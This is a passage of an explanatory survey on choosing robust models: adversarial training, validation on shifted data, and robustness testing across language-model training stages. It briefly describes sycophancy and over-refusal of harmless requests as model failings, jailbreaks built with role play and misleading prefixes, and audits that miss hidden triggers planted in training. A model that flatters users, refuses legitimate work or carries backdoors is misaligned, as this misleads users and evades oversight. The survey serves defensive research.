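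Later work has found this overfitting in other settings and clarified when it matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four attack strengths on CIFAR-10 and finds the overfitting more severe when attacks may change pixels more. It is relatively mild with a limit of 2 instead of 8, so a developer who trains against very weak attacks loses less by keeping the last checkpoint. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern in a broader form of robust training, which prepares a model for the worst shift of the whole data distribution within a set distance. Researchers have since proposed remedies, including newer kinds of augmentation, reweighting the training examples, and smoothing the model's numbers, but they still disagree about the cause.

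### Choosing on the wrong attack

Early stopping works when the validation attack resembles the attack the model will face. If the two differ, a developer may choose a worse model than if they had ignored attacks altogether, or at least one that is vulnerable in a different way.

An attacker who can't see inside a model has two main ways to fool it. In a transfer attack, they train their own models, make images that fool those models, and try the same images on the target. In a query attack, they send images to the target and use its answers to adjust them until one works. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at fifteen learning rates, without adversarial training, and tested them against both attacks. Lower learning rates made the classifiers more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks.

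They explain this by smoothness, meaning how gradually a model's error changes as the image changes. High learning rates tend to produce smoother models. The attacker's own models are usually smooth too, so images that fool them tend to fool a smooth target as well. But a query attacker has to change an image more to fool a smooth model. A less smooth model is harder to fool with images made on the attacker's own models but easier to fool with queries.

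For a single network, three ways of choosing the learning rate from their results lead to three different models:

| The developer chooses by | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack only | 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| Query attack only | 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |
| The worse of the two attacks | 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |

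Ordinary validation would also favour a learning rate of about 0.08 to 0.1, where accuracy peaks at 95% and the transfer attack succeeds almost every time. So choosing by validation accuracy does badly here, but so does choosing by robustness to a single attack. The attacks covered only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring learning rates mean little, but the gap between 49% and 0% is too large to put down to the sample size.

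Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of learning rate and three other settings, looking for high ordinary accuracy together with a high score on whichever attack did more damage. The best single network they recommend has 87% ordinary accuracy, 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack, which beats the compromise in the table on both attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. Averaging the outputs of seven networks gave 90% ordinary accuracy, 47% under transfer attack and 46% under query attack. Adversarial training still made a single network more robust, by 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against query attacks, but could take up to 40 hours per model on a graphics processor (GPU).

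### What the search costs

Testing candidate models for robustness takes little extra compute when they already exist, as checkpoints do. It takes much more when the developer wants to compare settings and each setting needs its own adversarial training run. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) found that the most robust form of adversarial training took up to seven times as long as standard training.

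Adversarial training also has more settings to tune. Mendes and colleagues considered two values each for learning rate, momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and batch size (how many images go into one step), which makes eight combinations for ordinary training. Adversarial training adds three settings, including the share of attacked images in each batch, which raise the total to 320 combinations. Many developers start with ordinary training and switch to adversarial training later. If they tune the three shared settings separately for each phase, the total rises eightfold to 2,560.

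Mendes and colleagues measured 19,208 configurations across three networks, two attack strengths for each, and training runs of different lengths. This took about 50,000 GPU hours, although no run was longer than 16 epochs. With the best settings in each case, tuning the two phases separately cut the error under attack by an average of 5%, which would bring an error of 50% down to 47.5%. In some cases the reduction was as high as 30%, so separate tuning may be worth trying where robustness matters a great deal, but the average gain is small for a search eight times as large.

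Mendes and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the search by using an attack that takes one step instead of up to twenty, on the grounds that settings that do well against the one-step attack tend to do well against the longer one. Mixing runs of the two made the search up to 2.1 times as efficient. This gain depends on both attacks ranking the settings alike, which is plausible for a short and a long version of the same attack, but the learning-rate results show that it can't be assumed for attacks of different kinds.

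In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned only the share of attacked images and the size of the pixel changes, on a grid of 900 combinations. Their search methods came close to their best results after about 50 trials. But the most robust region of the grid differed between handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, so a developer can't rely on copying settings that worked on other data.

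Duesterwald and colleagues also show why a developer shouldn't choose by robustness alone. The most robust setting for house numbers had 40.0% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.3% to 70.9%. They then searched again, allowing ordinary accuracy to fall by at most 14 points. The new choice had 38.3% accuracy under attack and 85.6% on ordinary images, a gain of almost fifteen points in ordinary accuracy for a loss of less than two points in robustness. A developer who sets such a limit before the search has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness, a decision that can easily be overlooked when both are combined into a single score.

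### One shift for choosing, another for the final test

A developer who chooses a model by its performance at an unfamiliar hospital needs another unfamiliar hospital for the final test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses this arrangement in a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The validation data, used to choose a model, differ from the training data in a similar way to the test data, but come from a different source. For recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the training, validation and test sets each use different cameras. For classifying land use in satellite images, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 or later.

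Koh and colleagues choose both the checkpoint and the settings on the shifted validation data, and ask other developers to save the shifted test data for the final evaluation. For six of the datasets, they compared this with choosing the settings on ordinary validation data. The largest gain was in detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, where accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.3%. The wildlife and satellite scores improved by about one point, and the other three changed little or not at all. On another benchmark, DomainBed, researchers found that ordinary validation did better.

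Even the tumour result is uncertain, because accuracy varied so much between training runs that the average gain of 4.5 points over ten runs has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The gain also came with a fall in accuracy at the familiar hospitals, from 98.7% to 93.2%. This is a trade-off, unlike using robustness to break a tie between equally accurate models, and a hospital group that will use the software mostly on its own patients could reasonably reject it.

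Using separate shifts for validation and testing keeps model selection from inflating the final score, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen model will be robust to other shifts. If the validation hospital stains its tissue differently and the next hospital uses a different scanner, the developer may choose a model that handles the different stain but fails on images from the different scanner. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. They suggest validating on a similar but distinct shift, which works only if someone knows in advance which shifts are similar.

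The arrangement also leaves fewer hospitals for training and testing. The tumour data come from only five hospitals, and a developer who reserves one for choosing a model can't also train the model on it. Adding its images to the training set afterwards would produce a new model, which nobody has compared with the alternatives. Only one hospital is left for the final test. More tissue slides from that hospital would make the estimate of accuracy there more precise, but wouldn't show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. Koh and colleagues caution developers against fitting their methods to this one hospital by testing on it repeatedly.

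Attacks are harder to divide up in this way. A developer could choose a model by the lower of its scores under transfer and query attacks and save a third kind of attack for the final test. But since attackers can adapt to the model, passing that test would be only weak evidence that it can withstand a fourth kind.

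## The case for testing a language model throughout training

An X-ray classifier is trained in a single run with a clear end date. A large language model goes through several kinds of training in sequence, each starting from the model the previous one produced, and the developer may still change the instructions and software around the model afterward. The argument for testing throughout is that every stage produces a new candidate to accept or reject, and that a developer who waits until the end has usually spent too much to start again.

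### From pre-training to an assistant

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training sequence for an open language model with 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective collection, and a further stage lets the model take in longer documents. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't yet work well as an assistant.

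In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to prefer the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount for Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|
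| Pre-training | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text on science, mathematics, code and reasoning | About 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then more mathematics and code | About 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | About 2.9 million examples |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs |
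| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | 29,800 prompts |

Developers call the last three stages "post-training" because they come after pre-training. The term is easy to misread, because the model is still changing during these stages when it is tested for robustness. A robustness test after pre-training may come months before anyone has an assistant to release.

### Why "after training" has no single date

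A model's scores can change a lot between training stages. When Liu and colleagues extended their model to long documents, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. They then compared four mixtures of extra training text and kept one that raised the score to 81.5 but somewhat lowered the score on long documents. Their first attempt at preference optimisation also left the model less accurate than before that stage, and they fixed this by switching off a mechanism that spreads work among the parts of the network. Testing after each of these stages let them fix both problems where they arose. These tests measured ability and don't show whether robustness changes as much, but a robustness score from before such a stage also describes an earlier version of the model.

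A short recheck during training can stop a developer from building on a gain that has already disappeared. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training scored about two points higher than a comparison model at repairing software after fine-tuning. The researchers tested both again 10, 15 and 20 steps into reinforcement learning, and the lead remained. With one run of each model and only 20 steps, this is weak evidence about a full course of reinforcement learning.

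A system built on a language model can keep changing even when the model doesn't. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean everything around a model that guides its work, such as instructions, reusable skills, connections to tools and rules for running them. A developer who gives an assistant access to email creates a new way to attack it without changing the model's parameters.

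Open models make it even harder to say when training ends. Liu and colleagues released six checkpoints, one from each major stage. The pre-trained checkpoint was an intermediate step for them, but another developer can download it and train it into a model they never see. "After training" could therefore mean after pre-training, after reinforcement learning, after the latest change to the harness, or after another developer's fine-tuning.

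### Trial runs in place of twenty full ones

A developer choosing among twenty X-ray classifiers can train all twenty, but twenty full pre-training runs of Instella-MoE would take 142 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead compared designs in trial runs of 200 billion tokens each, less than 3% of the full run. Twenty such trials would use a little over half the tokens of one full run. One change to the network's design raised the average benchmark score in a trial from 49.86 to 50.33, and they kept it, although that is a small difference on which to base a run 35 times as long.

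Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, notes that developers often call such experiments "derisking runs". Its researchers Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest also paid for work such as synthetic data and basic research, so the figures don't show how much went into choosing between candidates. But they suggest that much of the work, and probably many of the important decisions, came before the final run.

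One of those decisions is the data mixture, meaning the proportions of code, web pages, and other text in the training data. Full pre-training on every candidate mixture isn't feasible, as *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes, so developers use small stand-ins called proxy models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains a method called RegMix, in which the developer draws many random mixtures, trains a small model on each, and fits a formula that predicts a model's score from the proportions. The developer then applies the formula to a large pool of untried mixtures and uses the one with the best predicted score for the large run. This assumes that a mixture that does relatively well for a small model will also do relatively well for a large one.

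That assumption often fails. At small scale, benchmark accuracy can be noisy or no better than guessing, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), and *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small runs become inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and code. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that even a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Their explanation starts from a single training step, which changes the validation error by about

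$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient of the error on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the error on the validation data, and $H$ describes how sharply the validation error curves. The first term is the benefit of data that push the model in a useful direction. The second is usually the harm from overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset A reduces the error by $10\eta-100\eta^2$ and dataset B by $8\eta-40\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error more than B (0.090 versus 0.076), but at 0.05, B reduces it more (0.30 versus 0.25).

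Wang and colleagues therefore train the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned billion-parameter models. This fix takes little compute and is convincing for ranking datasets by validation error, though a billion parameters is still small.

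Robustness is harder to rank this way because a test needs a model that already has the behaviour being tested. A developer can measure how much typos worsen a small pre-trained model's performance. But they can't use a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests to find out which data mixture will make the eventual assistant hardest to trick. Developers can therefore use trial runs to do some robustness tests at the start of a project, but have to leave the others for a later stage.

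### Augmentation with reworded prompts

The nearest equivalent of a rotated X-ray is a reworded prompt. A paraphrase, a few typos or an irrelevant remark changes the input but not the right answer. If a user asks which planet is the largest and adds that they think it's Saturn, the answer is still Jupiter.

Language models often give in to such remarks, a failing called sycophancy. They can also fall for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in role play. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as cases where the model should ignore something added to the prompt. They give the model the clean prompt, record its answer, and train it to produce the same answer when the prompt includes the remark or the jailbreak. In a second version,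 they train the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean one.

This training uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as the correct answer, whereas the correct label for an X-ray comes from a radiologist, so the developer doesn't have to write new answers whenever the model or the rules for its behaviour change. But the model must already behave well on the clean prompt, or the training will make it consistently wrong. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when the jailbreak was added.

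Consistency training changes the usual order of training and testing because it needs a model that already gives good answers, so it belongs somewhere in the middle of training. The developer also has to test the model to find out which examples to train on.

### What counts as unfamiliar text

X-rays from another hospital are clearly unfamiliar to a classifier trained at one hospital, but it is much harder to say what would be unfamiliar to a language model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens from across the web. Liu and colleagues point out that the companies behind most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, disclose their training data only partly or not at all, so researchers can't tell whether the training data included a test question.

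A tester can still give "unfamiliar" a definite meaning. The tester can use text written after the developer collected the training data, much like the later satellite images that Koh and colleagues set aside, or private documents that were never online. The tester can also define unfamiliarity relative to one stage of training, for example by fine-tuning a model on English customer complaints and testing it on Portuguese ones. Pre-training may have included plenty of Portuguese, but the fine-tuning didn't.

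Current benchmarks often use the term "out-of-distribution" more loosely. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. Its test of out-of-distribution robustness rewrites short texts that express an opinion in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, a romantic writer or a tweet, or adds typos and stray spaces, and checks whether the model still recognises the sentiment. Shakespeare and the Bible are among the most widely copied texts, so their styles are hardly new to any of these models, but the combination of those styles with a sentiment task may be unfamiliar.

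This is a fair test of whether style hurts a model's performance, but passing it is weak evidence that the model can handle text that is truly new. It also doesn't separate good models very well. The twenty models with the best overall results scored from 82.4 to 91.6 on it, but from 47.4 to 99.5 on resistance to jailbreaks. Deniz and colleagues' main measure is the share of acceptable answers, which on its own doesn't show how far a model's performance has dropped from the plain version of the same texts.

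Deniz and colleagues found that models' scores on an out-of-distribution test correlated at 0.75 with their scores on a separate test with adversarially altered sentences. Corso and colleagues found robustness to shifts and to attacks largely independent in the models they scored. The results may differ because both of Deniz and colleagues' tests make small changes to short language tasks, which a generally stronger model would handle better.

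### Jailbreaks as tests and as training data

Developers use jailbreaks both to test a model and to train it, just as they use adversarial images. Irpan and colleagues used jailbreaks for testing, training and choosing between models, so they needed several collections. They built their training examples by adding role play, misleading prefixes and other tricks to requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. To choose a model, they scored candidates on HarmBench and on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. For the final measurement, they used two other collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, with some jailbreaks the model had been trained on and some it hadn't.

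Training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on matching answers cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two sets of these requests, it answered 75.5%, while the version trained on matching activations answered 88.3% but allowed far more attacks to succeed. Irpan and colleagues attributed part of the problem to how they chose the model. They had combined safety and helpfulness into one score, and some candidates with lower scores were a little less safe but much more helpful. Duesterwald and colleagues avoided this with image classifiers by setting a limit on the loss of ordinary accuracy before they searched.

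The training examples were also specific to each model. The filter left between 830 and 1,330 of them, depending on how readily the model initially refused. Old jailbreaks may fail against a retrained model, so attackers have to search for new ones after every stage, which is a good reason to involve them throughout training. The measured 2.9% covers only prepared attacks, not ones adapted to the trained model.

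### Choosing a checkpoint

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers manage reinforcement learning. It describes two kinds of decision about which version to keep, checkpoint selection and change acceptance. In change acceptance, the developer decides whether to replace the current version with one that includes a proposed change to the model or its harness.

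Zhang and colleagues also compare 14 software frameworks for reinforcement learning. They found that 13 have a mechanism for checking gains in ability and five have one for accepting or rejecting versions. None has one for what they call risk auditing, which covers unsafe behaviour, leaks of training data and the loss of earlier abilities. The standard tools make it easy to test ability throughout training, but developers have to remember to add robustness tests themselves, as the larger companies presumably do.

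Checkpoint selection matters in reinforcement learning because quality can jump up and down between nearby checkpoints, so the last one isn't a safe default. Testing every checkpoint on validation questions is slow, since the model has to write out an answer to each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, avoid this by reusing the training log. They look at the questions from the last stretch of training before a checkpoint, rank them by how unsure the model was of its answers, and keep the most uncertain few per cent. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those:

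$$\text{Score}(C)=\frac{1}{|W_p(C)|}\sum_{s\in W_p(C)}R_s ,$$

where $W_p(C)$ is the set of the $p$ per cent most uncertain questions before checkpoint $C$, and $R_s$ is the average reward for the model's answers to question $s$. With eight questions per step, a stretch of 100 steps and $p=3$, the score rests on 24 questions out of 800.

They tried this on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. When they trained on school mathematics and tested on four harder sets, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one in eight of twelve comparisons, though mostly by margins that were small compared with the variation between runs. The method is a clever way to save computation, and the results are encouraging but not decisive. Hard mathematics questions don't test robustness, but a developer could apply the same idea to logged attacks if training included attacks.

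Selecting a checkpoint doesn't always give a better model than keeping the last one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied runs in which the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points. In 60 runs on mathematics, they chose checkpoints by accuracy on roughly 310 validation questions, then compared them with the last checkpoint of each run on separate test questions. The average gain was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, a common practice, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. In adversarial training on images, by contrast, Rice and colleagues found that the last checkpoint could be much less robust than an earlier one. Chang and colleagues' experiments don't show which pattern holds for the robustness of language models,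 so a developer has to find out.

### Accepting or rejecting a change

Qi and colleagues' method for accepting changes alternates between the model and its harness. A round of reinforcement learning updates the model. A second program studies the failures from that round and proposes a revision of the harness, for instance an instruction to look up more than one document before answering. The updated model $W$ then does the same validation tasks with the current harness $H$ and the proposed one $H'$, and the revision goes in only if

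$$R_V(W,H')>R_V(W,H),$$

where $R_V$ is the average score on the validation tasks. A tie keeps the old harness.

Of 44 proposed revisions, 25 raised the score, 17 lowered it and two made no difference, even though each was meant to fix failures that had occurred. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the agent trained this way got 45.3% of the test questions right, compared with 40.7% for one whose revisions were all accepted without being checked.

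These decisions rest on small samples. OfficeQA had 53 validation questions, and the first accepted revision won by two. A revision with no real effect would pass a little under half the time. The 4.6-point test gap is five questions out of 109, with one trained agent per method. The check covers only the harness, and every update to the model is kept whether or not it helps. On OfficeQA, the validation score peaked at 60.4% and had fallen to 47.2% by the end.

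Qi and colleagues used ordinary tasks for validation, but a developer could add attacked versions of those tasks and reject any revision that made the agent easier to fool. Unlike a test at release, this would catch a harmful change before the next round of training builds on it.

### The reply from those who prefer a final test

A developer can still freeze a version. Before every release, the developer chooses the model, instructions, tools and filters, and can run a final test on that combination, as with any classifier. Deniz and colleagues test systems in this state, with the providers' content filters on, because that is what users encounter.

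A separate test set is more necessary when developers repeatedly use validation scores to choose between versions of a model. Qi and colleagues kept their test questions out of the training loop. At the start, their agent scored 30.3% on the OfficeQA validation set and 32.1% on the test set. The version they chose for its best validation score got 60.4% on validation but only 45.3% on the test. With so few questions, chance accounts for some of the gap, but picking the best of many scores on the same 53 questions probably accounts for a good deal of it.

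The reply is right about the final test, but the developer's options after a bad result depend on where the fault came from. A careless instruction in the harness takes minutes to remove, whereas a fault from pre-training may be too expensive to remove, or the test may miss it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that audits of a finished model recovered only about 17% of the hidden triggers planted during its training, against a baseline of 14%, and therefore gives priority to checks on the training data. A test before release also comes too late to prevent any harm the model does during training.

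## Do ordinary validation and augmentation already pick robust models?

For many natural shifts, the candidate model with the best ordinary validation score is usually also the most robust, so a developer would lose little by leaving checks for those shifts until after training. But the best-scoring candidate is often not the most robust to attacks, some kinds of image noise, or data on which a shortcut the model has learned stops working. Researchers disagree about how much these exceptions matter, partly because the standard test collections contain few cases where a learned shortcut fails.

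### DomainBed

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it does well on a source it has never seen. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty specialised training methods for this, but had tested them under such different conditions that the results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training under identical conditions.

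Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. The domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and those in Terra Incognita are pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. The researchers held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

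Ordinary training here means minimising the average error over all the training images, wherever they came from. It included augmentation, except on two datasets of handwritten digits. The researchers randomly cropped and mirrored the images, varied their colours and turned one in ten grey.

They chose among the 20 candidates in three ways. In ordinary validation, they held back a fifth of the images from each training domain and picked the model that was most accurate on them. In leave-one-domain-out validation, they left out each training domain in turn, trained a model on the rest, and scored it on the missing domain. They then retrained on all the training domains with the settings that did best on average. They also chose using images from the test domain. A real developer wouldn't have those images, so this result only indicates how much better selection might help.

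| How the developer chooses | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Leaving out one domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 70.7% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whichever way the researchers selected models. This supports augmenting the data, training normally and selecting models on ordinary validation data. Leaving out whole domains for validation gave worse results, although it sounds like a more robust way to select models.

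Most of that loss, though, comes from Colored MNIST, an odd dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. The colour usually agrees with the right answer in two of its domains and usually points to the wrong one in the third. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on this dataset with ordinary validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. The second score is probably low because only two domains remain for training, so each trial model learns from one and is validated on the other. If colour means the opposite in the other domain, a model that has learned to use colour does worse than guessing, and a model that has learned nothing can be selected instead.

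Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it scored 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 51.8% with ordinary validation and 70.2% when the researchers chose models using test-domain images. The search had produced a much more robust model, but the researchers did not find it with either of the practical selection methods.

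More data of the same kind doesn't help much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes an experiment that added a fourth domain. When colour agreed with the answer in the fourth domain too, accuracy in the reversed domain stayed far below accuracy in the others. When the fourth domain was also reversed, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical one. The model needed at least one training domain in which the colour shortcut failed.

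### Leaving out examples or whole domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, came to the opposite conclusion about how to choose. They begin with a bound on a model's expected error in a new domain. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$E_{\text{new}}\le E_{\text{seen}}+2\,(C_{mn}+C_n)+3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

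Here $E_{\text{new}}$ is the model's expected error in a new domain, and $E_{\text{seen}}$ is its average error on the $n$ training domains, with $m$ examples each. The two $C$ terms measure how easily models of this type can fit pure noise.

With three hospitals and $\delta=0.05$, the part with $1/\sqrt{n}$ alone comes to about 2.35, and an error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. But two of its terms depend on the number of hospitals and don't shrink when a developer adds more images from the same ones. This suggests that a model can be simple enough for new patients at familiar hospitals and still too flexible for a new hospital, and validation on familiar hospitals won't reveal the problem.

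Li and colleagues tested ordinary validation with linear classifiers on top of a fixed pre-trained network, where a single setting controls how closely the classifier fits its training data. They chose that setting using either held-out examples, as in ordinary validation, or held-out domains. Holding out domains gave better results in eight of eleven comparisons and was never more than 0.2 points worse. With the larger of two pre-trained networks, it raised accuracy on the wildlife cameras from 38.8% to 45.4%, and on PACS from 70.6% to 74.3%. The better classifiers were mostly simpler than those chosen by ordinary validation.

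Li and colleagues call their result decisive and blame the DomainBed finding on a search that was too sparse, since 20 random settings and three repetitions can't tune a deep network reliably. Their result is convincing for linear classifiers. But a developer who retrains a whole network has to cope with the noise that Li and colleagues removed, and train several extra models for every setting. Their six datasets also exclude Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, holding out domains lowered the DomainBed average by only 0.8 points, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Holding out domains is probably the better choice for a developer with many domains and few settings to tune, but neither method is clearly better with three domains and a large network.

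### How unfamiliar the test domains were

Another criticism is that many of DomainBed's test domains consist of photographs, and its larger networks had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the accuracy came from this pre-training by freezing the network and training only its last layer. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, this gave 67.9% accuracy, against 65.5% for retraining the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, it gave 45.9% against 77.1%. When they pre-trained the networks without labels, retraining the whole network was more accurate on Office-Home too.

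Useful knowledge from pre-training is welcome in a hospital, but it weakens DomainBed as evidence, because a high score on "unseen" photographs is a poor guide to performance in a domain that the pre-trained network really hasn't seen.

Yu and colleagues then compared ten training methods again, this time pre-training without labels and, on the two larger datasets, testing each model on two domains. With one type of network, Fishr dropped from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second. Small differences in score can cause such changes in rank. With the other type of network, the methods in second to sixth place were within 0.2 points of each other. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over a stretch of training, came first every time, two to three points ahead of ordinary training. So ordinary training no longer matches every specialised method, although SWAD also relied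 on ordinary validation.

In a side experiment, Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy they could gain by choosing settings on the test data. This is the most that any robustness check during selection could gain with those candidates. Across four groups of domains from two large datasets, the average gain over ordinary validation was between 0.07 and 1.26 points. When one choice had to serve three test domains at once, the gain fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. On data like these, a developer who waits until after model selection to test robustness loses very little accuracy.

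### Accuracy on the line

Why would ordinary validation work so well? Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a regularity that would explain it. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line,

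$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, 99.6% among 219 models on a new version of ImageNet, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

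The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so every model does worse on the shifted data, but the models keep their ranking. The best model on familiar data is therefore also the best on shifted data. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets about 87.5% on shifted data, and a model with 90% gets about 81.5%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose a classifier has to separate two clouds of points, and the shift moves both clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so the move hardly matters. The change in distance and spread still matters, but it affects all linear classifiers in the same proportion. When an attacker who knows the models chooses the direction, the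 relation can break down completely, so the line is no reason to expect ordinary validation to pick models that resist attacks.

It also fails for some shifts that nobody designed to cause errors. On tumour slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced the spread but didn't remove it. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, which fits their explanation.

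A year later, in *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the types of image damage that break the pattern, using networks from which they had removed many of the connections. The pattern held for brightness changes but broke down for pixelation and fine-grained noise. In one group of these networks, those with higher accuracy on clean images tended to have lower accuracy on noisy ones. No property they measured, including ordinary accuracy, was consistently the best predictor of robustness.

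These exceptions fit the results of Koh and colleagues. Validating on shifted data helped most on the tumour slides and little on the wildlife and satellite images, where accuracy on familiar data already predicts accuracy on shifted data fairly well. Choosing models by robustness seems to help where that relationship fails.

A developer can find out which case applies by scoring perhaps ten varied candidates on ordinary images and on any available shifted images. If the two scores rise together, ordinary validation is enough for that shift. This comparison is itself a robustness test during model selection, but the developer needs to run it only once for each kind of shift.

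### When the shortcut still works on the test

The strongest objection to the line is that the choice of test data may produce it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks can't detect a model's reliance on shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on the shifted data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows, which usually stand on grass in photographs, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Suppose one classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 88% of the time on any background. Another also uses the background, and is right on 95% of photographs with the usual background and 40% of the rest. If 95% of the familiar photographs have the usual background, the second classifier scores higher, at about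 92%. It still scores higher, at 89.5%, on a shifted collection where 90% do. The shape classifier scores higher only when fewer than about 87% of photographs have the usual background. If half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, it scores 88% and the other scores 67.5%.

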